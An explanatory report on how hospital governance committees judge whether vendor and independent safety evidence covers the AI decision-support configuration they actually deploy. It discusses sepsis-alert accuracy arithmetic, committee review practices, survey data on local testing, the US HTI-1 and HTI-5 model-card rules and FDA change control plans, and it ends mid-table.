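# Signed safety evidence for hospital decision-support AI: how governance committees decide whether it applies to the model they run

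## Hospital decision-support AI and the evidence offered for its safety

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information, warnings or recommendations. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on which of these programs count as medical devices, cites a 2014 federal list that includes computerised alerts, order sets, data summaries, diagnostic support and reference material. Much traditional CDS follows fixed rules, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. Artificial intelligence has added tools that do not follow hand-written rules. Some flag patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Others summarise long charts or suggest treatments.

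Nobody can check such a tool by reading its rules, so its safety case rests largely on tests, often run by someone outside the hospital. Third-party evidence means test results or safety reports from anyone other than the hospital, including the tool's vendor and independent testers. The hospital's governance committee, which approves, restricts, monitors or withdraws AI tools, has to decide how far to rely on this evidence.

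Governance committees face this decision often. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that, in a 2024 survey of 2,174 hospitals, 31.5% already used generative AI inside the electronic health record, the hospital's main system for notes, results and orders, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Among hospitals with predictive models, only about 47% tested most or all of them on local data for both accuracy and bias and also monitored them after launch. Adoption has kept rising since. A survey of 120 US health systems, covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*, found 75% using at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025.

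### Predictive and generative tools

A predictive tool turns a patient's data into a risk score and raises an alert if the score passes a set threshold. *From principles to practice* (Liu, Chen and Ko, 2026) describes one at Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan that estimates, every 15 minutes, whether a dialysis patient's systolic blood pressure will fall below 90 mmHg within the next hour. The alert threshold is a score of 0.35511, which balances missed episodes against false alarms. The dashboard rescales the scores so that clinicians see the threshold as 0.50. On test data, the tool caught 85.8% of the true cases and correctly raised no alert in 85.8% of the others.

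Those two percentages in the test report apply only at that threshold. Changing the threshold leaves the underlying model the same but changes its results: a lower threshold catches more true cases and causes more false alarms, while a higher one does the reverse.

A generative tool uses a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of writing to compose a reply to the text it receives. In a hospital product, that text usually combines the vendor's standing instructions (the prompt), parts of the patient's chart and perhaps retrieved guidelines. Chi Mei has used such a tool to support doctors on dialysis rounds since April 2024. Liu and colleagues state that it has not undergone prospective clinical validation, meaning a planned study that follows its performance in live care.

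Generative tools also fail differently from risk scores, which can be too high or too low. A generated summary can contain a wrong fact or an invented one (a "hallucination"), or omit something important. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) counted these errors in GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. It found inaccuracies in 10% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and clinically relevant omissions in 47%. Most of the errors had little potential for harm. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these rates should not be applied to current models, but the categories of error are still relevant. Omissions are a particular problem because a reader cannot see what is missing without going back to the chart.

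*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* notes that older alerts follow prespecified logic, whereas generative output may vary with prompt design, the amount and order of the information supplied, and updates to the model. A test result for a chart summariser therefore holds for a particular combination of model, prompt and input.

Tools of either type also differ in how much authority they have. Siru Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, proposes five levels: informational support, advice, execution after a human confirms, bounded action without case-by-case approval, and adaptive autonomous management. The level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so one product can operate at two levels in the same hospital. A sepsis alert that only notifies a nurse is advice. If the software also prepares an antibiotic order for a doctor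 to release, that action is one level higher, and evidence about the alert does not cover it.

### The supply chain, and who can change what

Several organisations usually stand between the people who train a model and the nurse who sees its output. For a chart summariser, a model developer trains the language model, a cloud company runs it on its computers, and a clinical vendor builds the product around it. The health-record system supplies the patient data and displays the result, and the hospital switches the summariser on. Each of them can change what appears on the screen.

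| Link | What it supplies | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The trained model | The model itself, its built-in refusals, and the version behind a general product name |
| Cloud host | Computing power and the connection to the model | Which versions remain available, content filters, default settings |
| Clinical vendor | The product that clinicians use | Prompts, retrieved documents, default thresholds, the choice of underlying model |
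| Health-record system | Patient data and the display | Data feeds, the matching of record fields to the tool's inputs, where and when the output appears |
| Hospital | Patients, staff and local settings | Local thresholds, who receives alerts, laboratory codes, local guidelines, whether the tool stays on |

Real supply chains can be longer. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), from a coalition of US healthcare organisations, warns that hospitals often cannot see all the subcontractors, offshore developers and open-source components behind a product. Healthcare Innovation's *Health-ISAC Report Warns Healthcare Leaders to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Oversight* reports that the sector's security-information network similarly advises hospitals to evaluate a vendor's suppliers as well as the vendor.

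Chains can also be shorter. In September 2026 OpenAI connected its ChatGPT for Healthcare to patient records, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026), so the model developer is also the clinical vendor. The vendor may also come out of a hospital. Pennic (2026), in *Mayo Clinic Platform Unveils EHR-Integrated Clinical Decision Support Engine Across 35+ Subspecialties*, reports on a product that puts Mayo's specialist guidance and 22 clinical calculators inside the record system. For predictive tools, the record supplier is commonly both developer and vendor. In the survey that Everson and colleagues analysed, about 78% of hospitals using predictive models had models from their record supplier.

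A hospital's control over its model depends heavily on which of these arrangements it has. Many hospitals reach a language model through Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. The online chapter *IT Infrastructure and Security* explains that the supplier then manages and updates the model, while the hospital looks after access, audit logs, the filtering of patient information and the rules for use. The hospital can therefore decide in some detail who uses the model and for what, but not when the model changes. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that instead ran a language model, Qwen3-235B, on its own premises and connected it to its record system. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with the model. A hospital that holds the model files itself can keep a version for as long as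 it likes, but it also has to run and test the model.

Most hospitals have less leverage than that. In a survey reported by TechTarget, 74% of health systems complained that depending on their record vendor's AI plans was holding them back. Alaap Shah, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green who advises hospitals, notes that developers often hold the logs and performance data a hospital would need to explain a failure. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) add in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that frequent software updates may alter a tool's risks, and that hospitals and their vendors often have not settled who is accountable for its performance.

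### The kinds of evidence a committee receives

Most documents that reach a committee are about a product. The most common is probably the vendor study, in which the company reports how its tool performed on a set of patients. Its usefulness depends on how much detail it gives, because clinicians cannot tell from an accuracy figure alone whether the patients resemble their own or whether performance is untested or erratic in some groups. FDA recommends that developers seeking to keep their software outside device regulation describe the data behind it and the results of validation studies so that clinicians can make these judgements.

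A model card is a short standard document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, training data, test scores and limits. For generative products, the card often comes from the developer of the general-purpose model and describes that model before the clinical vendor added prompts, documents and filters, so it is evidence about one component of the product rather than the whole.

A regulator's clearance allows a company to market a product for a stated use. The FDA counts software that analyses patient information to detect sepsis and raise an alarm as a medical device, but Joyce and colleagues observe that many documentation tools fall outside its authority. A committee may therefore have a clearance for one tool and nothing comparable for the next. Even for a cleared tool, *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends adding local validation, or testing on the hospital's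 own patients, data and workflow, whenever these differ materially from the setting in which the developers built the tool.

An independent test report comes from a laboratory, university or other body with no stake in the sale. The tester has one less reason to flatter the product, but may still have tested a different version from the one the hospital is about to buy.

An organisational certificate covers only the organisation that holds it. In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification in the responsible use of AI (HIT Consultant, 2026). Its standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, the monitoring and validation of safety performance, and transparency and training. A hospital that meets them has useful procedures for catching a bad tool, but neither this certificate nor one that a vendor holds for its own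 management processes contains an accuracy figure for any sepsis alert.

Any of these documents may be "signed" in either of two senses. A named person's signature shows who accepts responsibility for the report and can answer the committee's questions about it. A cryptographic signature, which the issuer computes from the file with a secret key, lets the committee check who issued the report and that nobody has altered it since. A report can have either signature without the other. "Signed evidence" means a report with a cryptographic signature.

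### A hypothetical hospital and its sepsis alert

The accuracy figures in these reports are easiest to understand as counts of patients. Imagine a hypothetical hospital with 10,000 admissions a year, 500 of them with sepsis. A vendor offers it an alert tool with a test report showing 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool leaves unflagged. If both figures hold at the hypothetical hospital, a year looks like this:

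| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| No alert | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 400 of the 500 sepsis cases and misses 100. It also flags 10% of the 9,500 patients without sepsis, which makes 950 false alerts. (The table assumes a single verdict per admission. Real tools may recalculate many times a day.) The share of alerts that are correct is the positive predictive value:

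400 ÷ (400 + 950) ≈ 30%

Seven in ten alerts are false, even though the tool has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 19 to 1, so a 10% error rate among them produces more false alerts than true ones.

The 100 missed patients may be worse off than if staff did not expect alerts at all. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which includes failing to act because no prompt appeared. A nurse at the hypothetical hospital who has come to expect an alert may take its absence as reassurance.

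Positive predictive value also changes with how common the condition is among the patients, even if the tool stays the same. If only 250 of the hypothetical hospital's 10,000 admissions had sepsis, the tool would produce 200 correct alerts and 975 false ones at the same sensitivity and specificity, and its positive predictive value would drop to about 17%. Liu and colleagues make the general point that a model can separate sick from well patients acceptably and still be unsafe if its threshold is poorly suited to the local frequency of the condition, or if staff start ignoring the alerts.

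The 80% and 90% used in these calculations come from the test report and apply to the tested model, the exact version and settings on which the testers ran their safety tests. Patients at the hypothetical hospital will encounter the deployed configuration, which is everything that shapes the output there, including the model, prompts, retrieved documents, filters, thresholds and data connections. If the vendor has since retrained the model, or the record system delivers a laboratory value in different units, the 400 and the 100 are figures for a different system. Before deciding whether 80% is good enough, the committee therefore has to check whether the evidence in each document describes the deployed configuration.

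## How hospital committees review AI tools

At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, the committee that reviews clinical AI meets monthly for 90 minutes. Its *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* gives nine departments a vote: physician, nursing, pathology and radiology informatics (specialists in clinical computer systems), the chief medical office, the innovation office, ethics, information technology, and quality. Pharmacy, research and billing representatives advise without voting. Lawyers, compliance officers and someone from the patient-experience office attend when the committee needs them.

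Other health systems draw on much the same professions. A senior nurse and a senior researcher, both informatics specialists, co-chair the committee at UC Davis Health in California. *S.M.A.R.T. and S.A.F.E* (Williams, Callcut and colleagues, 2023) lists its members as practising clinicians, biostatisticians, epidemiologists, and staff from operations, IT, compliance and diversity. Hackensack Meridian Health, a large New Jersey network, divides the work among a steering committee, a clinical advisory group and a working group.

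Patients are mostly missing from these lists. In *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) reviewed published governance frameworks and found that they generally recommend including patient representatives, along with data scientists, clinicians, ethicists and lawyers. Michigan Medicine's closest equivalent to a patient representative is the guest from the patient-experience office.

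### Who can stop a deployment

Michigan Medicine's committee either endorses a tool or defers it. Endorsement needs the agreement of every voting member present, so any one of them can block it, and at least six of the nine departments must have someone in the room. Under the charter, sponsors "should" seek endorsement before a tool enters a clinical workflow, which is weaker than a ban on unendorsed tools. In practice, the IT department looks to the committee before it commits staff to a project, so sponsors would probably struggle to get a tool installed without endorsement.

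These powers apply before launch. The charter contains no procedure for withdrawing a running tool and no schedule for reviewing tools after launch. UC Davis's committee has, however, taken one model out of use because of doubts about whether the model's inputs were fair to all patients.

### From request to approval

At Michigan Medicine, a request goes first to the committee's co-chairs. They meet the person asking, confirm that the need is real, and check whether the hospital or one of its existing vendors already has something similar. They also find out whether the hospital has clean data to test the tool on. The UC Davis committee first asks what the tool is for, how the hospital will measure its effect, and whether the departments that would have to use it support the idea. It declined to take one model further because that support was missing.

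The reviewers also need to decide how much scrutiny the tool deserves. UC Davis uses risk categories from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The same categories appear in *Assurance Reporting Checklist (ARC) for Trustworthy Health AI* (2024), a draft from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, technology companies and patient groups. The categories run from I to IV and depend on how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight the software's output carries. If the committee treats sepsis as a critical condition, an alert is in category II if it only informs care, III if it drives care, and IV if it diagnoses or treats. A sponsor can therefore lower an alert's category by describing it as background information, so the committee has to ask how nurses will use it.

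CHAI has since produced a more detailed risk tool, outlined in its *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026). The tool rates a product as low, medium or high risk on a series of factors. The hypothetical hospital's sepsis alert would rate as high risk for closeness to the patient, because clinicians use it in making decisions about care. It would rate as low risk for human oversight if a nurse or doctor reviews every alert before anyone acts. For this kind of tool, that low rating understates the risk, because a missed patient produces no alert to review. The alert misses 100 patients with sepsis in the hypothetical hospital's year.

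Next comes the request for evidence. The most widely circulated list of questions for US hospitals is probably the one in Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, voluntary guidance from September 2025. It advises hospitals to ask vendors:

- how they tested and validated the tool for its intended use
- whether they will tune or validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients
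- how they looked for bias, and in which populations
- what risks and limitations they already know about

Joint Commission and CHAI suggest collecting the answers in a model card.

Specialists then assess what the vendor has sent. Reviewers at UC Davis ask whether the developers trained and tested the model on patients similar enough to the hospital's own, and whether it performs at least as well as existing methods. They check whether it performs worse for vulnerable groups and whether it is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 20 in every 100 patients given a 20% risk develop the condition. They also ask whether the FDA has cleared the product, by what route, and whether the clearance covers the hospital's intended use. The accuracy they require depends on the risk the tool poses.

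One item on CHAI's draft checklist that a committee could easily overlook is whether every input will be available when the tool needs it. A developer who trains a model on old records can include diagnoses that staff entered after the patient had gone home. The model may then score very well in a test on completed records but do much worse on the ward, where those entries do not exist yet.

Between March 2021 and the 2023 account by Williams and colleagues, the UC Davis committee evaluated 20 models and approved 14, some only on condition that a pilot succeeded. It sent 11 of the 14 to the hospital's own data scientists and biostatisticians for further analysis. These figures come from before most hospitals had to consider generative tools, but they suggest that outright refusal was rare and extra analysis was normal. Hussein and colleagues report that Duke University Health System had 52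 models under its own system of checkpoints when its staff described it, but they give no approval rate.

### Silent runs and pilots

Michigan Medicine's committee can have a new tool run in the background for six months before it reaches clinicians. During this silent run, the tool scores patients using live data, but nobody treating them sees the scores. Staff later compare the scores with what happened to the patients.

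Background runs are worth the delay because test results often do not carry over from one hospital to another. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside evaluation of a sepsis model from the records supplier Epic. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of patients with and without sepsis, far below the performance Epic advertised at the time.

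The length of the run determines how much a committee can learn from it. In six months the hypothetical hospital would have 5,000 admissions, 250 of them with sepsis. Even if the vendor's 80% sensitivity holds there, chance alone would make the measured figure vary, and the usual approximation for a 95% range is:

80% ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 250) ≈ 75% to 85%

At the hypothetical hospital, six months of data, with about 250 sepsis cases, would be enough to reveal a tool whose true sensitivity is only 65%. One month, with about 42 cases, would give a sensitivity range of 68% to 92%, which is too wide to tell a good tool from a mediocre one. Even six months is too short for small groups of patients. If one group accounts for 25 of the 250 cases, its range runs from about 64% to 96%, so a serious weakness in that group could go unnoticed.

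If the vendor updates the model in the fourth month of a six-month run, the result averages two versions, and only one of them will be in use afterwards. Michigan Medicine's charter does not require the version to stay fixed during the run.

A silent run also cannot show whether nurses respond to the alerts, ignore them or come to depend on them. CHAI therefore follows the silent evaluation with a pilot involving real users in a limited part of the hospital, before wider deployment. Its draft checklist has a formal checkpoint before the pilot, another before full deployment and a third that the hospital repeats for as long as the tool is in use.

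Approval often comes with conditions, as it did for the UC Davis models that first had to pass a pilot. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to decide during contract negotiations who will monitor the tool. They recommend more frequent checks for tools that inform or drive clinical decisions than for those that help with paperwork. CHAI's outline also includes a yearly review of each vendor, as well as criteria agreed in advance for retiring a tool.

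### How much hospitals test

The best evidence on how many US hospitals come close to this level of careful review is a survey by the American Hospital Association (AHA), which added questions about predictive models to its yearly technology questionnaire in 2023. The AHA sends the questionnaire to hospital chief executives and asks them to pass it to whoever knows most about the hospital's health IT. The hospitals describe their own practices, and nobody inspects their tests.

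The most quoted result comes from a study of the 2023 answers in the journal *Health Affairs*. As Healthcare Dive reported, 61% of hospitals had tested their models for accuracy on their own health system's data, and 44% had tested them for bias. People often attach these percentages to the wrong number. Bielick and colleagues, for example, apply them to "2,425 US hospitals using predictive models". But 2,425 is the number of hospitals whose responses the researchers analysed, according to EMARKETER's *Most US hospitals aren’t testing their predictive AI models for bias*. Only 1,696 of them, which MedTech Dive gives as about 65%, used such models, and the 61% is a share of those users. (The plain division gives 70%. The lower figure probably reflects weighting to make up for hospitals that did not reply.)

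Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that testing for both accuracy and bias had increased by 2024. Everson and colleagues analysed the same 2024 survey with a somewhat different sample and got slightly lower figures. Healthcare Dive reported much higher figures from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal brief by ASTP, the health department's technology office.

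| Analysis | Survey year | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 2023 | 62.6% | 45% | not given |
| Huang and colleagues | 2024 | 70.7% | 56.9% | 58.1% |
| Everson and colleagues | 2024 | 65.6% | 52.9% | 53.3% |
| ASTP, as Healthcare Dive reported it | 2024 | 82% | 74% | 79% |

The federal figures are higher most likely because they include hospitals that tested only some of their models. Huang and colleagues counted a hospital as testing for accuracy only if it tested all or most of its models, and Everson and colleagues used the same standard for all three activities. The stricter count is more useful for a patient, since a hospital that tested its readmission model may never have tested its sepsis alert. By that standard, about a third of hospitals with predictive models did none of the three activities in 2024.

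Even the stricter count may include some hospitals that have not tested their AI tools on their own patients. The 2024 question was about data from "their hospital or health system", so a small hospital in a large group could answer yes based on a test on patients elsewhere in the group.

#### Size and resources

Hospitals with more money and staff are more likely to test AI tools locally. In the 2023 data, local testing was more common among hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or had built their own models. *Predictive AI Adoption Climbs as Hospitals Tighten Governance* describes the same pattern in the later data, where medium and large hospitals, urban hospitals and users of the leading record system were more likely to report local checks for accuracy and bias.

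Smaller hospitals are also less likely to have these tools. In 2024, half of critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, used predictive AI, compared with 80% of other hospitals. As a result, fewer patients are exposed to untested tools, but a small hospital that adopts a tool has fewer specialists to examine it and fewer cases to test it on.

Researchers disagree about what to expect of hospitals with limited resources. Hussein and colleagues propose five levels of governance, so that a hospital can aim for the level its resources allow. Bielick and colleagues question whether hospitals that lack the resources to evaluate AI safely should use it at all, and they want vendors to supply ready-made tools for local validation. Because a single hospital may never see enough cases of a rare condition, they suggest that similar hospitals pool their data. Matching governance to resources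 makes sense for low-risk tools such as appointment scheduling, but it is harder to defend for a sepsis alert, because a missed case is as dangerous in a small hospital as in a large one.

#### Generative tools

The 2024 AHA survey covered whether hospitals used large language models in their record systems, but its questions about testing were only about predictive models. It therefore provides no national figure for how many hospitals test their chart summarisers.

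Everson and colleagues compared hospitals' use of generative AI with how they tested their predictive models. Use was highest, at 61%, among hospitals that did just one of the three activities for most of their predictive models. It was 40% among those that did all three and 28% among those that did none. The hospitals answered between April and September 2024, and adoption has changed since.

### Joint Commission and CHAI

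National guidance has begun to specify what a review should contain. The September 2025 guidance from Joint Commission and CHAI covers seven areas, including governance, data security and staff training. It recommends a formal governance structure, led by a technically qualified person, with regular reports to the hospital's board. The structure does not have to be a new committee.

The guidance is fairly flexible on local validation. Hospitals should find out whether developers tested the tool for the populations the hospital serves, and make sure that someone has tuned or tested it on local data. The hospital can do this itself or with the vendor. After launch, hospitals should keep validating the tool, compare its outputs with known results and report errors to their leaders and the vendor. The guidance recommends treating a near miss or harm involving AI like any other patient-safety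 event, including when performance drops sharply after an update.

A hospital could follow all of this and still rely heavily on the vendor. Sharing the work is sensible where the vendor has better testing software, but if the committee leaves local validation entirely to the vendor, the results are still vendor evidence, even if they come from the hospital's own patients.

On 27 May 2026, CHAI (2026) released governance playbooks covering eight areas, including risk assessment, AI lifecycle management and dealings with third parties. More than 100 healthcare organisations contributed. The accompanying tools include an intake questionnaire, a model card template and sample contract addenda from two health systems, Mercy and Kaiser Permanente. CHAI's outline recommends checking vendors before purchase and agreeing contract terms that cover transparency, audit rights and the right to end the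 contract.

The playbooks are also the framework for the Joint Commission's voluntary certification, which opened in June 2026. Any healthcare organisation can apply, even one that the Joint Commission does not accredit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The certificate covers the organisation, not any AI product, so a certified hospital still has to judge each tool.

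Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. The announcement does not include the number of tools the network has reviewed or refused, or any tool's performance.

### The missing question about versions

A committee could ask every question quoted so far and still not learn whether the vendor tested the model it is now selling. Michigan Medicine's charter and UC Davis's published review questions do not mention model versions, although the UC Davis questions cover patients, metrics, peer-reviewed studies and FDA clearance in some detail. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to ask how the vendor tested the tool, but do not advise them to ask exactly which version and settings the vendor tested.

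A vendor could answer all of those questions truthfully by citing a study of last year's model. If a UC Davis reviewer asked whether the developers had tested the model on similar patients, the vendor's "yes" would be correct for the tested model but might not be for the deployed configuration.

For changes after launch, Joint Commission and CHAI recommend a clear channel through which vendors can report model updates that might call for an extra performance check. *Healthcare AI Supply Chains Need Lifecycle Risk Control* goes further and proposes contract clauses on managing updates, notice of changes and rollback to an earlier version. These measures help a hospital track a tool from the day it signs the contract, but they do not establish that the tool matched its test report on that day.

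CHAI's 2024 draft checklist comes closest to closing the gap between the safety evidence and the model a hospital runs. Its opening table has a column for the versions of both the application and the model. In the worked example, version 1.0 of an application that predicts asthma attacks in children runs version 2.0 of the model. Recording the two separately is useful because a vendor can replace the model without changing the product's name or version number. But the column records the versions described in the paperwork, so someone at the hospital still has to compare them with those in each study and those on the wards.

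It is not known how many committees make that comparison. The AHA survey covered accuracy, bias and monitoring, and a hospital could answer yes to all three without having seen a version number. Using the same survey, Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their predictive models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A jump that large in one year may partly reflect a change in how hospitals answered the question, but a hospital that does not know who built its model is unlikely to know which version it is running.

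## What regulators require vendors and hospitals to document

The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't require vendors to answer its questions. Since January 2025, a US federal rule has required answers to some of them, at least for predictive tools that come with a hospital's record system. That requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

### The 31 facts about a predictive tool

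The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, for a time called ASTP) certifies health-record software for the US health department. Certification is voluntary for software companies, but hospitals rely on certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of US hospitals use certified software. A condition of certification therefore works much like a legal duty on record vendors.

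A rule known as HTI-1 added such a condition for AI. Certified software that supplied a predictive tool had to make 31 facts about it available, which the rule calls "source attributes". Most people call the result a model card. *Decision support interventions* (2024), ONC's guide to the requirement, sets out the attributes in nine groups:

| Group | Attributes | What they cover | How many the vendor could mark "not available" |
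|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, funder, what the tool produces | 0 |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions | 0 |
| Cautions | 2 | Uses to avoid, known risks and limits | 0 |
| Development | 4 | Who was in the training data, which demographic inputs the model uses, relevance to the intended setting | 0 |
| Fairness | 2 | How the developer checked for and reduced bias | 0 |
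| External validation | 4 | Where, how, by whom and on which patients someone tested the tool outside its original data | 4 |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on the developer's data and on outside data, studies of patient outcomes | 3 |
| Maintenance | 4 | Monitoring over time, results on local data | 2 |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance | 2 |

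The 11 attributes in the last column include most of what a committee needs to judge whether a test result will apply to its own wards. A vendor that had never tested its sepsis model outside the original hospital could meet the requirement by stating that no such information was available, which is still useful to know.

None of the 31 attributes is a version number or a release date. HTI-1 did require release and revision dates for decision support based on published evidence, such as an alert that follows a clinical guideline. A hospital could therefore look up the date of a guideline alert but not the date of a sepsis model, even if the vendor had retrained it. The attributes on updates describe how often the model changes, but not which version produced each performance figure. The software did have to let selected hospital staff record extra attributes, so a hospital could have added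 the version itself.

Record vendors had to complete the attributes only for tools they supplied. If a hospital bought its sepsis alert from another company, the record vendor did not have to give the hospital any information about the alert, even when it appeared inside the record. Developers also decided for themselves whether a product met ONC's definition of a predictive tool.

HTI-1 also required record vendors to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied. They had to analyse each tool for risks to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, take steps to reduce those risks, and control how they acquired and used data. They had to keep the attributes and these practices under review.

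### HTI-5 removes the requirement

On 28 October 2026, ONC published the HTI-5 rule, which removes the source attributes and the risk-management duty. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule also removes the duty to keep the attributes up to date. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, GAO's report to Congress on the rule.

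According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a medical AI blog, ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter, adds that ONC had seen no benefits large enough to justify the cost. In the introduction to the rule itself, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC predicts that lower barriers will bring more developers into the market and give hospitals more choice.

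The health department expects the HTI-5 rule to save $1.55 billion across the 21 certification criteria it removes or revises, so the model cards account for only part of the savings.

A large majority of those who commented on the model cards wanted to keep them. Some said that bedside clinicians had never been the main readers, and that the cards mattered most to the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. The wording of HTI-1 supports this view. ONC's guide required access only for "a limited set of identified users", whom each hospital could choose, although Pennic describes the old requirement as a display for clinicians at the point of care. A nurse answering a sepsis alert has no reason to look up who funded the model. Low use at the bedside is therefore weak evidence against the cards. A better test would be how often committees used them to approve or refuse a tool,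 but neither side appears to have counted.

ONC accepted a similar argument about security. It had proposed dropping all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after healthcare providers objected that they would have to check for these protections themselves. Gayed reports that small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract. Gayed defends treating AI differently, saying that federal rules keep the protections buyers cannot easily verify and leave it to the market how vendors explain their models. But a hospital cannot find out what data trained a model by using it, just as it cannot confirm encryption by using the software, so the small providers' argument seems to apply equally to model cards.

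From 28 December, a committee will have these facts only if the vendor agrees to supply them. Nonalgorithmic recommends making the 31 attributes a term of the purchase agreement, and asking for them again with every model update. Given the gaps in the old list, a committee should also obtain:

- the exact version and settings behind each performance figure, and the date of the test
- the developer's own risk analysis and what it did about each risk
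- a commitment about who will monitor the tool after launch, and how often
- the same information about tools that come from companies other than the record vendor

HTI-5 does not stop a vendor from supplying cards it has already written. A committee with predictive tools in use would benefit from saving copies of the current cards before the end of the year to compare with whatever the vendor sends later.

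### Which tools the FDA reviews

ONC's point that safety is the FDA's job holds only for software that the FDA regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law, keeps some CDS out of the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
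2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a healthcare professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth is the hardest for AI tools to meet. A doctor can check a penicillin warning against the allergy list in seconds, but has much less to check when a risk score is built from hundreds of inputs.

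In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read the third criterion narrowly and counted software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a set of options. The FDA relaxed this in the January 2026 version and now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option when only that option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other criteria. The law itself has not changed, so the FDA could reverse this policy. For now, the policy makes it easier to sell, without FDA review, a tool that suggests a single treatment.

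The FDA still regulates sepsis alarms as devices because it is concerned that clinicians have too little time to review the basis for urgent warnings. The hypothetical hospital's committee should ask the vendor for the alert's FDA clearance. If the vendor says the alert is not a device, the committee should ask it to explain why in writing, criterion by criterion.

The FDA does not examine the accuracy of a tool that falls outside device regulation before it is sold. The committee has no public clearance summary to read, and the device rules do not require the vendor to report injuries or malfunctions. The FDA recommends descriptions of data and validation for such tools, but it does not check them or require them to name a version. Many of these tools had model cards only because of HTI-1. After December, a tool that suggests treatments and is built into the record system could reach a hospital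 without any federally required evidence about its performance.

### Changes to a regulated device

A device company seeking FDA clearance submits test results for the current version of its software. It normally needs a new clearance if it later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The company itself decides whether a change meets that threshold, and it records smaller changes in its own files, which hospitals will not see.

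That arrangement is awkward for AI, because a company may want to retrain its model every few months. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which lets a company get its future changes approved in advance. The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

- **A description of the changes.** The company lists the specific modifications it expects to make, such as retraining on newer data or accepting results from another make of laboratory analyser.
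- **A modification protocol.** This covers the data it will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests each new version must pass, and how it will release the update.
- **An impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device application. Once it has authorised the device and the plan, the company can release any change listed in the plan without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol and the new version passes the tests. The device must keep its intended use. For example, a plan for an adult sepsis alert could cover retraining, but could not turn the alert into a tool for diagnosing pneumonia.

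The pass mark matters a great deal to the hospital. The FDA expects planned changes to maintain or improve a device's safety and effectiveness, but a test on a limited number of patients usually needs some margin for chance. Suppose that the plan for the hypothetical hospital's alert accepts any retrained version whose sensitivity and specificity are no more than two percentage points below the original. An update that only just passes would have 78% sensitivity and 88% specificity:

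| Hypothetical hospital, one year | Original version | Update that just passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged | 400 | 390 |
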